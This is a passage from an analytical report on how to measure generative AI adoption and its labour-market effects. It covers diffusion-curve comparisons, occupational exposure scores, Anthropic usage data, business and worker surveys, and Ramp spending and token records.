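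A low price helps explain generative AI's quick start. Most people can try a chatbot free on a device they already own. Early PC users had to buy an expensive machine, and early internet users needed a modem and a subscription. In the earlier version of the paper, 34 percent of people used generative AI outside work after two years, compared with 5 percent for PCs after three years.

The difference is smaller at work, which is the more important comparison for jobs. In 1984, 25 percent of workers used a computer for their job. The earlier version put work use of generative AI at 27 percent in late 2024 and concluded that it had spread as fast as the PC, while the newest version concludes that it has spread faster. In the companion series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, work use was 31 to 33 percent in the second half of 2024 and 45 percent in spring 2026. An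 employer who bought computers in 1984 usually made a larger commitment than an employee who tries a free chatbot, so equal rates of use don't imply equal changes in how people work.

The comparison also depends on the chosen start dates. Bick and colleagues based theirs partly on ChatGPT's answers to questions about the first mass-market products, and other dates are defensible.

| Level of use | Years since the mass-market date | Years since an earlier date |
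|---|---|---|
| PCs: 25% of workers in 1984 | 3 | 7 from the Apple II and its rivals (1977), or 11 from the first microprocessor-based computer (1973) |
| Internet: 60% of people in 2002 | 7 | 19 from the introduction of its basic protocol, TCP/IP (1983) |
| Generative AI: 62% of adults aged 18–64 in spring 2026 | 3.5 | 6 from GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI offered to developers (2020) |

AI's lead grows if only the PC's start date is moved, to 1977. If only AI's start is moved, to 2020, its lead over the internet nearly disappears, because AI then takes six years to reach a level that the internet reached in seven. With the earlier date for every technology, AI is far ahead again. The finding that people took up generative AI quickly holds under any consistent choice of dates, but a claim that it spread "twice as fast as the internet" means little unless the start dates are given.

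### Testing a forecast's schedule

Past curves are most useful for checking whether a forecast requires unusually fast adoption. In the worked model, depth of use was 3 percent under the slow-adoption forecast and 30 percent under the fast one. The logistic formula gives the speed at which AI use would have to grow to get from 3 to 30 percent, assuming a ceiling of 90 percent. The table compares this speed with that of earlier technologies, using the same ceiling for the internet and 100 percent for factory motors.

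| Change | Speed (b) per year |
|---|---|
| Electric motors in US factories, 5% to 78% in 30 years | 0.14 |
| Internet use, 20% to 60% in 5 years | 0.39 |
| Hybrid corn in Iowa, 12% to 88% of acreage in about 4 years | about 1.0 |
| AI depth of use, 3% to 30% in 5 years | 0.53 |
| AI depth of use, 3% to 30% in 2 years | 1.34 |

The two-year schedule would need AI to spread faster than hybrid corn did in Iowa, even though farmers could plant the new seed without reorganising their farms. Anyone who proposes it should explain why offices would change more quickly. The five-year schedule is demanding because AI would have to spread faster than the internet did, and the internet figure counts only first use. But Iowa's farmers adopted hybrid corn faster than that, so history doesn't rule it out. A forecaster could reasonably start with a range of lags from a few years to a few decades, then narrow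 it with evidence about particular firms and tasks.

A diffusion curve can't show how capable AI is. Capability affects the ceiling on adoption, because people won't keep giving AI work that it does badly. But the ceiling is the hardest part of the curve to estimate from early data, and laws or customers' preferences can keep it low even if AI is very capable. The speed of adoption is no better as a measure, since a cheap product of modest value can spread faster than an expensive one that transforms an industry.

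The simple logistic curve also assumes that the product and its ceiling stay the same. Griliches later described time in the hybrid corn analysis as "essentially exogenous", meaning that the curve rises over time without accounting for how the technology improves. This was a reasonable simplification for hybrid corn, where a constant ceiling fitted the data well in most areas. It is much less reasonable for AI, because developers release better models every few months.

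Suppose the technology with the 30 percent ceiling has reached 19.6 percent in year 5. Adoption is growing by 5.4 percentage points a year, but it is past the halfway point, so the curve predicts that growth will soon fade. Then a new model makes the technology useful to 90 percent of potential users. If the curve's speed parameter stays the same, growth jumps to 12.3 points a year. The previous five years of adoption data would not have predicted this jump, though tests of the new model might have.

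## What occupational task data can and cannot show

To judge where AI use might level off, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much work AI could do. Economists usually get one by taking a list of the tasks in each job and asking raters whether AI could help with each one. The answers don't depend on whether any firm has bought AI, so they bear on capability more directly than job counts do. But the raters rely on short written descriptions of the tasks and don't watch AI do them.

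### From task lists to exposure scores

American studies usually take their task lists from O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor. It divides each occupation into short statements of what workers do, with survey data on how often they do each task and how important it is. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi, 2026) used a version with 923 occupations and 18,796 tasks.

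Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) used an earlier version to produce the best-known exposure scores, in *GPTs are GPTs*. They asked raters to imagine an average worker with a laptop and a language model, and to judge whether the model would cut the time needed for each task by at least half with no loss of quality. Raters labelled a task E0 if it would not, E1 if a chatbot alone would, and E2 if a chatbot alone would not but software that could be built around the model would. They used E3 for tasks that require the model to handle images, and the researchers counted these as E2.

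O*NET lists 13 tasks for customer service representatives, and the table applies the rubric to seven of them. The labels are one reasonable reading of the rubric, not the published ratings.

| Task, shortened | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Contact customers with answers or the results of an investigation | E1 | A chatbot can draft the message |
| Keep records of conversations with customers | E1 | A chatbot can turn rough notes into a record |
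| Recommend improvements to products or billing | E1 | The work is mostly writing |
| Talk to customers, take orders, cancel accounts | E2 | The AI needs access to accounts and has to suggest replies during the call |
| Refund money or adjust bills | E2 | The AI needs access to the payment system |
| Decide whether an insurance policy covers a loss | E2 | The policy may be longer than the 2,000 words the model could read |
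| Compare disputed goods with invoices | E0 | Somebody has to inspect the goods |

The other six tasks, such as working out charges and passing complaints to the right department, would probably all be E2. That makes three E1 tasks, nine E2 tasks and one E0 task.

Eloundou and colleagues calculated three scores from such labels. The lowest counts only E1 tasks, which here gives 3/13, or 0.23. The highest counts E1 and E2 tasks equally, which gives 12/13, or 0.92. Their main score, β, counts each E2 task as half, which gives (3 + 0.5 × 9) / 13, or 0.58. This example weights all tasks equally, but the researchers gave double weight to tasks classified as core in O*NET.

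A couple of disputed labels can change the result. The rubric puts tasks that need a lot of human contact in E0. A rater who put talking to customers and selling them new services there would get a β of 0.50 for customer service representatives. A study that counts only occupations above 0.5 as exposed would then leave out all 2.8 million of them. Raters often disagree this much. Human raters and GPT-4 agreed on only about 66 percent of β ratings, and GPT-4 agreed with itself on 76 percent when the researchers reworded the rubric.

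By these scores, about 80 percent of US workers worked in occupations where AI could speed up at least a tenth of the tasks, and 19 percent worked in occupations where it could speed up at least half. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict when firms would use AI.

### A second index

Mouchel and colleagues kept the labels and the 50 percent threshold but changed how tasks are rated. They used seven newer AI models as raters and described a 2026 system that can browse the web and operate ordinary office software. They gave the raters news and research about AI in each kind of work, and told them to split each task into steps and label it by the step that takes the most time. In one version, they weighted the raters to match records of how people use Claude.

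In that version, court reporters score 0.21, compared with 0.96 in the 2023 ratings, while paralegals score 0.86, up from 0.53. The two indices still rank occupations similarly overall, with a rank correlation of 0.91. They are therefore more reliable for comparing broad groups of jobs than for describing any one job.

The number of exposed workers depends mostly on how much credit E2 tasks receive. The 2023 ratings put 5.5 million US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5 if E2 tasks get no credit, 36.2 million if they get half credit, and 74.1 million if they get full credit. Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle this choice, but the right choice does depend on the question. A test of capability should give E2 tasks full credit, provided the imagined software would work. A forecast of next year's hiring should give them much less, because many firms have yet to build or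 buy that software.

### Old ratings and incomplete task lists

The 2023 ratings are based on a model that could read about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about the past year unless the user supplied it. Current models can read a whole insurance policy, so the insurance task in the table would now be rated E1.

Rating the tasks again with newer models doesn't give a clear answer, because the models give different ratings. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and others that applied the 2023 rubric with three newer models and found that average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6. The models' rankings of occupations also barely correlated, according to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*. LISER's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* adds that the choice of model could reverse the predicted effect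 on employment. This is also a problem for studies of employment records, many of which use exposure scores to decide which workers to compare.

The task lists also change slowly. O*NET's *Office of Management and Budget Clearance* shows that new data from workers and occupational experts usually cover about 100 occupations a year, and covered only 78 in 2025. At 100 a year, covering all 923 would take about nine years. O*NET also uses job advertisements, machine learning and other sources, and updated at least some information on every occupation in 2025. But its newest release added or updated emerging tasks for only 49 occupations, according to its release notes. The 13 tasks listed for support agents, for example, do not include correcting a chatbot's replies.

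Most scores also distinguish too little between trivial and critical tasks. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that barbers come out as fairly exposed because the scores don't reflect how important each task is to the job. Cutting hair is a barber's main work, but it is one entry on a list that may also include keeping accounts and ordering supplies. Some newer indices weight tasks by time, which helps with barbers but not when a short task matters most, such as a pharmacist's final check of a prescription.

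Exposure scores also treat tasks as if they were independent. Eloundou and colleagues point out that some tasks have to be finished before others can start. If AI prepares a refund in seconds but a manager approves refunds once a day, the customer still waits until the next day.

### Why 90 percent of tasks need not be 90 percent of jobs

Suppose 100 support agents work a total of 4,000 hours a week on ten tasks, and AI can do nine of them. The tenth task, settling disputed complaints, takes 1,200 hours, or 30 percent of the agents' time. The other nine take 2,800 hours, and if checking the AI's work takes a fifth as long as doing it, agents will spend 560 hours on checking. The company then needs 1,760 hours of human work a week, or 44 agents, which is a 56 percent cut in jobs even though AI does 90 percent of the tasks. If quicker service brings in 50 percent more enquiries, the company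 needs 66 agents, 34 percent fewer than it started with.

Checking AI output can take even longer. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Few companies use AI this heavily, but the finding shows how human attention can limit the work a firm gets from AI.

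The share of tasks automated can also understate job losses. Automatic telephone switches, for instance, took over only one of the operators' tasks, yet they roughly halved the number of operators in the cities that installed them.

### Observed exposure

Exposure scores don't show whether anyone uses AI for a task. Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, therefore combined the 2023 ratings with records of how people use Claude. They call the result observed exposure and published it in March 2026, in the same study in which they looked for a rise in unemployment.

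A task counts towards observed exposure only if its β rating is at least 0.5 and it appears at least 100 times in work-related use of Claude. Its weight then ranges from 0.5, if users only work on the task together with Claude, to 1, if they hand the whole task to Claude. An occupation's score is the average of these weights, with tasks that take more time counting for more. Suppose keeping records takes 20 percent of a support agent's time, and half of the use of Claude for that task is automated. If the weight rises in proportion to automated use, it is 0.75, and the task adds 0.15 to the score.

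Massenkoff and McCrory found that 94 percent of tasks in computer and mathematical occupations were feasible for language models, but that Claude covered only 33 percent. Coverage was highest for computer programmers, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. About 30 percent of workers worked in occupations with no coverage.

Part of the gap between 94 and 33 percent arises because collaborative use counts half. If people did all the counted tasks together with Claude, a score of 33 percent would mean that those tasks fill 66 percent of working time. The score can also overstate use, because a task that just passes the threshold of 100 records counts as much as one with a million. It reflects how many kinds of task people bring to Claude rather than how much of each task Claude does, so the share of work it does could be far below 33 percent.

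Observed exposure also inherits any mistakes in the 2023 ratings. If the raters wrongly labelled a task E0, it never counts towards the score, however often people use Claude for it. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) concludes that a score built this way is not independent evidence of adoption. But excluding tasks rated E0 probably removes little, because they made up only 3 percent of Claude's use.

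Some evidence suggests that the score adds useful information. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections of job growth between 2024 and 2034 are 0.6 percentage points lower for every 10 additional points of coverage. The 2023 ratings alone have no such relationship with the projections. But the projections are forecasts by other analysts, not actual job losses.

### Why feasible tasks go unused

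Massenkoff and McCrory give the example of authorising drug refills and sending prescription details to pharmacies. In the 2023 ratings, this is a task that a chatbot alone could speed up, but the researchers saw no sign of Claude doing it. Clinics may be slow to change their procedures, or the law may require a person to do the work. The rating may also be wrong, because a chatbot can't do much without the patient's records. Or clinics may already use a medical product that runs on another company's model. Each explanation could apply to many of the other tasks that Claude wasn't seen doing.

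The best evidence for delay comes from comparing places with access to similar AI. *From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) analysed a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. Workers in more exposed occupations were more likely to use generative AI, but the share of workers using it ranged from under 3 percent to about 25 percent across countries. Exposure was more likely to lead to use in countries where more people regularly used computers at work and more received training. Differences in how well models work in each language are unlikely to explain such a wide range. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on interviews at 58 companies, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI, which takes longer than buying it.

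The 2023 ratings also appear to overstate what is feasible. They place 41 percent of tasks in the classes that need extra software or image capabilities, while the newer raters in the study by Mouchel and colleagues put only 12 to 24 percent there. The old ratings are also poor predictors of which feasible tasks people use Claude for. When one feasible task has recorded use and another has none, the old rating is higher for the task with recorded use only about 54 percent of the time, counting ties as half. For the newer ratings, the figure is 60 to 64 percent on the same coarse scale. However, six of the seven newer raters labelled more tasks E1 than the 2023 ratings did, so the old ratings are too low for some tasks.

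Some of the gap must come from use of other companies' models, because Anthropic can't see what people do with ChatGPT or specialised legal software. In a June 2026 report, Anthropic compared observed exposure with what about 9,700 Claude users said AI could do in their own jobs. The users' estimates were higher than observed exposure but lower than the 2023 ratings, which is consistent with Claude's records missing some use and the ratings being too generous. But Anthropic asked users what AI could do entirely on its own, a stricter standard than halving the time a task takes. Also, about 30 percent of respondents had computer and mathematical jobs, compared with 4 percent of US workers.

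None of this evidence shows how much of the gap each explanation accounts for. Graded tests on professional tasks can directly measure whether AI can do those tasks, and records from several AI companies would show how much AI use is missing from Claude's records.

### How use of Claude has changed

Since early 2025, Anthropic has published the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. Anthropic sorts the conversations it samples by O*NET task and by whether users hand the work over to Claude or collaborate with it.

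The range of tasks people use Claude for has grown little recently. In *Learning curves*, Anthropic (2026) reported that in about 49 percent of jobs, people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks, almost unchanged from three months earlier, in November 2025. The figure counts a task once it has appeared in any sample, so it does not measure whether people now use Claude more for tasks already counted.

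The split between automated and collaborative use has moved back and forth. In *Economic primitives*, Anthropic (2026) reported that 41 percent of conversations on Claude.ai, its chat service, were automated in January 2025 and 56 percent were collaborative. Automated use led by 49 to 47 percent in August 2025, but collaboration led again by November, at 52 to 45 percent. Collaboration rose slightly further by February 2026.

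Companies can also connect Claude to their own software through its API (programming interface). Automated use was more common there than in chat, but the automated share of API use fell sharply between November 2025 and February 2026. Automation could still have risen overall, because programming work was moving from chat to the API. Suppose the automated share falls from 45 to 43 percent in chat and from 80 to 70 percent in the API, while the API's share of all use grows from 30 to 60 percent. The overall automated share then rises from about 56 to 59 percent, even though it fell on both services.

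The June 2026 report has no new figure for task coverage or the overall split. By then, much of Claude's use consisted of long tasks for AI agents, and Anthropic had changed its methods. The report does show that the amount of conversation a task takes can depend heavily on the product. A typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in Anthropic's chat and office products but a single instruction in Claude Code.

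Even a clear trend in these reports would describe only one company's customers, who do far more programming than most workers. Coverage could rise because people are giving AI new kinds of work, or because they have switched to Claude from a competitor. New features can also change the figures. Claude Code, for instance, splits a programming job into many small requests, which Anthropic's system may label as different tasks.

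### What a change in the gap can reveal

Exposure scores bear mainly on the slow-capability forecast. If AI really could do most office tasks, that forecast would be wrong however little firms used it. But the scores can't distinguish the fast forecast from the slow-adoption forecast, because both predict highly capable AI. Observed exposure is more useful for distinguishing those two, because the fast forecast requires use to spread quickly across feasible tasks. But low observed exposure at any one date fits both the slow-capability and slow-adoption forecasts.

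Changes in the gap are more informative than its size because some errors stay the same over time. Suppose Claude's records miss half of the tasks that people give to AI. If recorded coverage rises from 30 to 40 percent, true coverage has risen from 60 to 80 percent. The records would greatly overstate how much feasible work is left, but they would correctly show that coverage had grown by a third. This works only if Claude's share of AI use stays about the same and the list of feasible tasks stays fixed, since adding newly feasible tasks could widen the gap even while use was spreading.

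The timing of the change can help separate the two slow forecasts. If people start using AI for a task years after tests showed it could do the work, slow deployment was probably the cause. If use jumps soon after a better model comes out, the older models were probably not good enough. Tasks for which AI goes unused through several generations of models, as might happen with drug refills, need a closer look because the reason could be either a legal barrier or a mistaken rating.

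## What adoption surveys and usage records measure

Records of Claude use cover one company's customers. Surveys reach far more firms and workers, but their results look contradictory. For late 2025, three American surveys gave AI adoption rates ranging from 18 to 78 percent. The 18 percent figure comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey, in which the Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they use AI. The Real-Time Population Survey, in which Bick, Blandin and Deming ask workers whether they use generative AI for their job, gave 41 percent. The 78 percent figure comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty, in which the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta questions executives about their firms.

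### Counting firms, workers and jobs

All three figures could describe the same economy. Imagine one with 100 firms and 1,000 workers.

| Type of firm | Number of firms | Workers in each | Firms using AI | Workers at firms using AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 90 | 2 | 11 | 22 |
| Medium | 9 | 20 | 6 | 120 |
| Large | 1 | 640 | 1 | 640 |
| Total | 100 | | 18 | 782 |

A survey that counts every firm once gives an adoption rate of 18 percent. Weighting each firm by its number of employees raises the rate to 78 percent, mostly because of the one large firm. If 410 of the 782 workers at the firms that use AI use it themselves, a survey of workers gives 41 percent. Employment in the real economy is almost as concentrated. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of US firms but provide 56 percent of employment.

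In the real data, weighting explains only part of the gap. When Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) weighted the Census answers by employment in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, the adoption rate rose from 18 to 32 percent, closing 14 of the 60 points between the lowest and highest figures. The 32 percent figure suggests that the questions and the people answering them matter more than differences in samples and units, which Allen thought were probably the main reason the surveys disagree.

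The Atlanta Fed gave executives a list of seven technologies that included robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A factory with robots on its assembly line could count as an adopter even if nobody there used a chatbot. When the Atlanta Fed counted only language models, the adoption rate was 54 percent. The Census question covers AI in general but only over the past two weeks, and respondents may think it refers to substantial use.

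The surveys also differ in who responds and in sample size. Executives should know what their firm has bought, but they may feel pressure to report that it is using AI. The person who fills in the Census form may know less, and at the end of 2025 about 10 to 11 percent of respondents answered "do not know". The Atlanta Fed survey had 1,032 responses, compared with about 20,000 for each round of the Census survey.

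At least one survey seems to be wrong. The Census Bureau also asked firms whether their workers use AI for work tasks. Bonney and colleagues weighted the answers by employment and found that 41 percent of employees worked at a firm where anyone did. Yet in the Real-Time Population Survey, 41 percent of workers said they used AI themselves. Both figures could be right only if nearly everyone at those firms used AI and hardly anyone elsewhere did. The worker survey includes government staff and self-employed people, whom the Census survey leaves out, but they are too few to explain the conflict. Either firms don't know about much of their employees' AI use, or the worker survey, which people answer online, attracts too many AI users.

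### A new question and a higher rate

Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". By this measure, adoption rose from 4.6 percent at the start of 2024 to 10 percent in September 2025, according to Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. The bureau then began asking about AI use "in any of its business functions", and the rate in the first survey with the new question was 17.3 percent.

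The bureau had interviewed respondents and found that many misunderstood the old question. Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes the bureau's explanation that some did not think of their business as a producer of goods or services. Others answered no, then mentioned in the interview that they used AI for hiring, accounting or project management. Among five large industries Allen compared, the new wording raised the rate by 47 percent in professional services and by 159 percent in manufacturing, where a firm might use AI in its offices but not on the factory floor.

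*The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) recalls a September 2025 chart titled "AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies", which showed AI use at firms with at least 250 employees falling from about 14 to 12 percent over the summer. The chart predated the survey's switch to a broader question. With the new question, the rate for these firms was around 30 percent by February 2026 and 40.7 percent by October. The old question had probably missed more than half of their AI use, so the dip was poor evidence that large companies were losing interest.

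Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* puts the Census Bureau's rate of AI use among all firms at 24.6 percent in the two weeks to 4 October 2026. This may be the last figure that anyone can safely compare with earlier ones, because the bureau changed the wording again on 19 October to comply with an executive order. It now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)" and gives new examples, such as marketing and coding, which might prompt more people to say yes. IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026) reports that 13.9 percent of firms now don't know whether they use AI, but nobody has established that the new name is the reason.

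### How far AI reaches inside firms

Between November 2025 and early 2026, the Census Bureau added questions about what firms do with AI. About 117,000 businesses responded, roughly a tenth of those it asked. Among adopters, 57 percent used AI in three or fewer of 15 business functions, which included finance and customer service. Adopters most often used it in sales and marketing (52 percent), strategy and business development (45 percent) and IT (41 percent).

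Most adopters had added AI without reorganising, like the factories that connected an electric motor to their old line shafts. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI and Employment*, reports that 64 percent had changed nothing about the business in order to use AI, while 15 percent had trained staff and another 15 percent had built new workflows.

Only about a tenth of the adopters had used AI to take over a task from an employee. Among these firms, the share saying that AI had taken over a large number of tasks rose from 2.4 percent in 2024 to 7.1 percent in 2026, and the share saying a moderate number rose from 13 to 22 percent. This is one of the few signs in the Census data that firms that hand work to AI go on to hand over more. But different firms answered in the two years, and there were many more adopters by 2026. If 18 percent of firms use AI, a tenth of those have replaced tasks, and 29 percent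 of that tenth have replaced more than a few, then about one firm in 200 has used AI to replace more than a few tasks.

The reported effects on employment were just as small. 2.0 percent said AI had reduced their total employment over the previous six months, and 2.3 percent said it had increased it. Two years earlier the figures were 2.6 and 2.8 percent.

Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more functions, and firms that had invested more in changing their operations for it, were more likely to report a decrease in employment. Once they accounted for both, the number of tasks workers used AI for made no clear difference. This fits the idea that giving employees a chatbot rarely affects headcount until the firm redesigns the work around it.

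The finding is only a correlation, and it is based on few cases. About 400 firms reported a cut, if adopters responded in proportion to their numbers. Firms that used AI more broadly also tended to perform better commercially, so financial trouble is not an obvious reason for firms to have both bought AI and cut staff. The finding doesn't conflict with the study in which firms that bought AI grew by 10 percent, because a small minority can shrink while the average adopter grows.

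Hale (2026), in *New data claims small businesses haven't expanded their use of AI*, reports an even slower change in a survey of small businesses. The number of AI tools they use rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in three years. This count is a crude measure of how deeply businesses use AI, however, because one good chatbot can replace several specialised products.

### Hours of use

Worker surveys come closer to measuring depth because they ask how often and for how long people use AI. In November 2025, 35 percent of workers had used generative AI for their job at least once in the previous week, but only 12 percent had used it every day. The polling company Gallup found that 8 percent of workers used AI daily in mid-2025.

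Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker* publishes the newest results of the Real-Time Population Survey. In August 2026, 40.5 percent of workers used generative AI for their job, almost the same as in November 2025 and less than the 43 percent that TechInformed reported for January and February 2026. The rapid growth of the previous year had at least paused, though one low result doesn't establish a decline. Workers spent 5.3 percent of all work hours using AI and estimated that it saved them 2.1 percent. If users work average hours, they spend about 13 percent of their work time using AI, or around five hours in a 40-hour week.

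If half of that saving turned into job losses, as in the worked model, there would be about 1 percent fewer jobs, compared with 0.3 percent fewer in the model's slow-adoption forecast. Workers may overestimate the time they save, however. The saving is also consistent with either capable or weak AI. With 40 percent of work exposed, it implies a depth of about 10 percent if AI can do half of the exposed work, or about 50 percent if AI can do only a tenth.

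Comparing workers in similar jobs helps distinguish slow adoption from limits on what AI can do. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) linked survey answers to detailed job tasks. In 80 percent of occupations and for 40 percent of tasks, at least a fifth of workers used generative AI, but in most of these occupations and tasks, fewer than half did. Some people used AI for many more tasks than others who did similar work, and exposure scores explained only about half of the variation between workers.

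Two accountants with the same task and access to the same models have the same AI capability available to them. If only one uses AI for the task, the other may be held back by habit, a lack of training or an employer's rules. This is some evidence for the slow-adoption forecast, but it is weaker than it looks because a single task description can cover both simple and difficult work, and the accountant who uses AI may use it for only a small part of the task.

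Use was lower in Europe. About 12 percent of workers in the 35 countries Henseke studied used generative AI for their job in 2024. He found no clear sign that adoption had removed tasks from people's jobs or added new ones by the time his data ended.

Worker surveys count the hours people spend using AI, so they miss work that AI does without an employee, such as answering customers directly. This gap will matter more as agents improve. Hours of use could even fall while firms hand over more work to AI.

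### Firms' plans and what they did

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Anyone can check their answers against the adoption rate six months later, which is rarely possible with forecasts of AI adoption.

Highfill and Samuels, in *AI Expectations and Outcomes*, compared firms' plans to adopt AI with their actual adoption from 2023 to 2026. At first, firms overestimated how fast they would adopt it. In the third quarter of 2023, their plans implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent in six months, but it grew by 14 percent, as TechInformed reported. Adoption then exceeded plans for a while. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of firms expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were using it in the second quarter of 2026. Firms in finance and professional services still underestimated their own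 growth.

On average, plans came within 2 percentage points of actual use. Always predicting no change would have done about as well, because adoption under the old question grew by about 1.6 points every six months between early 2024 and September 2025. The recent plans are better evidence of foresight, because adoption rose by about 3 points and firms' plans were off by only about 1.

In the latest comparison, adoption again exceeded firms' plans. Firms' answers in spring 2026 implied that about 22 percent would use AI by the autumn, according to Bonney and colleagues, and the actual rate in early October was 24.6 percent. If the fast forecast is right, firms should keep exceeding their plans, by growing margins. An overshoot of 2 or 3 points slightly supports that forecast, but it covers only whether firms use AI at all, because the Census Bureau doesn't ask how much of their work they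 expect to hand over to it.

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero et al., 2026) reports a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. On average, the executives predicted that over the next three years AI would raise productivity by 1.4 percent and cut employment by 0.7 percent. Employees expected it to raise employment by 0.5 percent. These forecasts cannot be checked yet, and the executives have limited experience to base theirs on, since they use AI themselves for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

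### Payments and tokens

Payment records avoid the problem of respondents who don't know or misread the question. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and pays bills for businesses, counts a customer as an AI adopter if it paid for any AI product that month. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that adoption by this measure rose from 46.6 percent in December 2025 to 56.8 percent by October 2026. Ramp's figures are more than twice the Census rate, but the two series grew by similar amounts in a little under a year, about 10 points for Ramp and 7 for the Census.

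Part of the difference comes from who Ramp's customers are. Sizov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, notes that the card is popular in Silicon Valley and that large companies using other providers, such as American Express, are missing. Ramp's index also undercounts some use because it excludes free tools and AI features built into other software, according to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026).

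| Measure | Newest figure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Census survey | 24.6% of firms, early October 2026 | Farms, businesses without employees, and use the respondent doesn't know about |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 40.5% of workers and 5.3% of work hours, August 2026 | Workers over 64 and AI that runs without an employee |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% of employment, November 2025 | How many of the firm's employees use AI |
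| Ramp adoption index | 56.8% of its customers, October 2026 | Firms that pay in other ways, free tools and AI inside other software |

Ramp's index counts a company that buys one subscription the same as one that spends millions, so spending amounts are a better measure of how heavily firms use AI. In October 2026, the median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI, while firms in the top 10 percent spent $801 and those in the top 1 percent spent about $10,200. According to Kharazian, 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Total spending therefore reflects a small group of companies, mostly in technology and finance, whereas national employment depends on the other 99 percent.

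Spending has grown quickly even outside that group. PYMNTS's *Corporate America’s Top 1% Spend $7,400 Per Employee on AI* (2026) put July spending per employee at about $650 for the top 10 percent. It also reported that the top 1 percent spent more than 600 times as much as the typical company, which means the typical company spent no more than about $12. By October, spending had grown by 38 percent in the top 1 percent, about 23 percent in the top 10 percent and roughly a third or more at the median. However, these groups can contain different firms each month, and a third more than $12 is still very little.

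Spending is a poor measure of how much firms use AI when prices are falling. Developers charge many business customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. In October, customers' spending on tokens rose by 2.1 percent at OpenAI and 0.5 percent at Anthropic, but the average price of a token fell by 21 percent. If the price fell by that much at both companies, the number of tokens used at each grew by more than a quarter in one month. But token counts don't measure finished work, because an agent can use many tokens on a failed attempt, and a better model may need fewer for the same job.

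The timing of token use gives a clue about whether people are directing the work. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens, 2026) found that business token use follows the working week. Sunday's share of that use fell from 9.8 percent in late 2025 to 6.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, close to Sunday's 6.5 percent share of card transactions. If agents worked around the clock without people, Sunday's share of token use should approach one seventh, or 14.3 percent.

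This is good evidence that employees at Ramp's customers still start most of the AI work there, but it doesn't show that AI does little of their work. An employee can start several agents on a Tuesday and check the results that afternoon, which would add nothing to Sunday's share. That would also fit the OpenRouter records, in which agents' share of AI use rose steeply over roughly the same period. Sunday's share may have fallen partly because the early heavy users were programmers who worked at weekends, and ordinary office workers have since started using AI too.

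### What happens when a better model arrives

The most useful measurement would track firms that already use AI before and after a better model is released. These firms have signed a contract, connected at least some of their data and trained some of their staff. They often get the new model through a product they already pay for, so access is not an obstacle.

Suppose a group of such firms gives AI 10 percent of their customer enquiries. Tests on a sample show that the old model can resolve 40 percent of enquiries and the new one 80 percent. With the old model, depth of use is a quarter, because the firms hand over 10 of the 40 percent that AI could resolve. They may be holding back because staff have to check its answers for mistakes. If so, a more reliable model should lead them to hand over more within months. If the firms then give AI 60 percent of their enquiries, depth rises to three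 quarters. If they still give it 10 percent, depth falls to an eighth, and something other than the AI's ability is limiting its use.

A quick rise in depth at many firms would be strong evidence against the slow-adoption forecast. It would fit the fast forecast if it continued with each new model, and the slow-capability forecast if it was limited to simple enquiries. No rise would support the slow-adoption forecast only if the test results showed that the new model was better at the enquiries these firms receive. A comparison group of similar firms still using the old model would help to rule out other explanations, such as a seasonal change or a new marketing campaign.

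Nobody has published this measurement for a broad group of firms, and the closest available figures conflict. Workers used AI for 5.2 percent of work hours in early 2026, according to TechInformed, and for 5.3 percent in August, although developers released stronger models in between. The small change is consistent with slow adoption, but the survey doesn't follow the same firms over time and misses agents that work without an employee.

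Among Ramp's customers, by contrast, customer service departments' share of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department rose from 0.8 percent in June 2026 to 13.3 percent in October. A change that fast suggests at least some firms can hand over a new kind of work to AI within months. Better models may be the reason, but falling prices could also explain the increase, since Kharazian expects this work to rely on cheaper and faster models. Because so few firms do most of the spending, a handful of large customers could have produced much of the increase.

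## Direct tests of AI on paid work

A researcher can test whether a better model could take over more of a customer service department's work by giving it some of that work and grading the results. The researcher can do this on the day the model comes out, before any firm has bought it, connected it to company records or trained staff to use it, so the deployment lag does not affect the score.

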